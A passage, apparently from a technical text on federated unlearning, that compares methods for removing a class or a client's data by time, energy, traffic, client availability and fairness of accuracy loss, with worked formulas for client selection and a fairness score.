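| Class | 5,188 s, 1,833 MB | 187 s, 14.5 MB | 2,285 s, 291 MB |
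| Samples from one client | 5,014 s, 1,611 MB | 96 s, 5.7 MB | 640 s, 62 MB |

Retraining took about an hour and a half whatever the request, much as in the worked example. With sharding, the time depended strongly on how widely the data were spread across shards. PURGE took four times as long to remove the class as to remove one client, because the ten authors' data were in more shards.

For the class request, retraining used 637 kJ of energy (about 0.18 kWh), while HERD used 17.5 kJ, about a thirty-sixth as much. HERD was also 28 times faster. The comparison did not include relabelling or neuron zeroing, so we can infer little about either from these ratios. Image classifiers that clients train by FedAvg may also behave differently.

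One result is relevant to requests that only part of the federation acts on. SimNPO, which corrected only the server's model, took just 121 seconds and 0.6 MB for the class. But within ten rounds, the server's model had regained up to 6.4 percentage points on the score for recall of the authors, because it learned from uncorrected smaller models. With HERD, the score rose by 0.5 points.

### Who does the work

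In the worked example, retraining for one client's request transfers 440 GB, of which that client sends and receives about 4.4 GB. Each of the other 99 clients must transfer the same amount for a removal it did not request. On a phone with a limited data plan, 4.4 GB is a real expense. If all 100 clients made such requests one after another, the total would reach 44 TB.

Handling requests together would reduce this burden, because one retraining run can leave out any number of samples. Wei and colleagues suggest collecting requests for individual samples before acting on them. The first person to ask then waits longest, and the old model stays in use in the meantime.

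Retraining also requires the other clients to still be available. Nguyen and Pham (2026) argue in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* that a method that needs every remaining client may be impractical, because participation is often voluntary or intermittent. If 30 of the 100 clients have left permanently, retraining cannot recover what the model learned from their data, because it starts from scratch. Relabelling and zeroing start from the old model and can keep part of what it learned from those clients.

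Nguyen and Pham's remedy is to retrain with only some of the remaining clients. During the original training, the server records how closely each client's updates agreed with the overall direction of the model ($\bar{s}_i$) and which way they usually pointed. When a client asks to leave, the server computes how similar each remaining client's direction is to the departing client's ($c_i$) and ranks the remaining clients by

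$$\beta\, \bar{s}_i + (1-\beta)(1-c_i)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a client with an agreement of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.55. A client with an agreement of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.70 and ranks higher, because its updates are less likely to bring back what the model should forget.

Compared with retraining by all remaining clients, this method cut communication by about 69% and computation by 57% to 61%. The records cover only the final layer, so they would take about 2 MB for all 100 clients with the ResNet-18 in the example. But the server needs access to each client's own update to that layer, which it doesn't have if encryption reveals only the sum of the updates.

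The experiments removed whole clients, so the ranking would need some adjustment for removing a class. Selection also concentrates the burden, because the same well-placed clients may have to work for every request. Clients the server passes over have no influence on the new model, and it may work less well for them.

### Who loses accuracy

Wei and colleagues measure a different kind of fairness, which concerns the result instead of the work. For each remaining client $k$, they compute the change in the model's loss on that client's data, $\Delta L_k$, and then add up how far these changes lie from their average:

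$$\sum_k \left|\Delta L_k - \overline{\Delta L}\right|$$

The score adds up how far each client's rise in loss is from the average rise. If the loss rises by 0.1 for two clients and by 0.4 for a third, the average rise is 0.2 and the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. A lower score means the rises are more even across clients. After one client was removed from CIFAR-10 with label skew, retraining scored 0.031 and FedMemPrune 0.044. The other six methods scored between 0.076 and 0.220.

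The fairness score doesn't capture harm that all clients share equally, so a method that raised every client's loss by 0.5 would get a perfect zero. Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they used SalUn's rule to choose which weights to reset. The fairness score was slightly better than FedMemPrune's (0.00035 compared with 0.00050), although test accuracy was 3.4 points lower. The score also excludes computation and traffic, so retraining can look almost perfectly fair even though it adds to both for every client.

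Zeroing saves the other clients work but can make the model less accurate for them. Without recovery, they do almost nothing after the scoring pass, and even with 20 recovery rounds each transfers only about 0.45 GB in the example. But after a single-client request, they may lose a class they still use. Recovery on their own samples can restore it, but this requires the work that zeroing was supposed to spare them. A hospital that still needs the diagnosis could keep using its copy of the old model, but that copy would still contain whatever the model had learned from the withdrawn samples.
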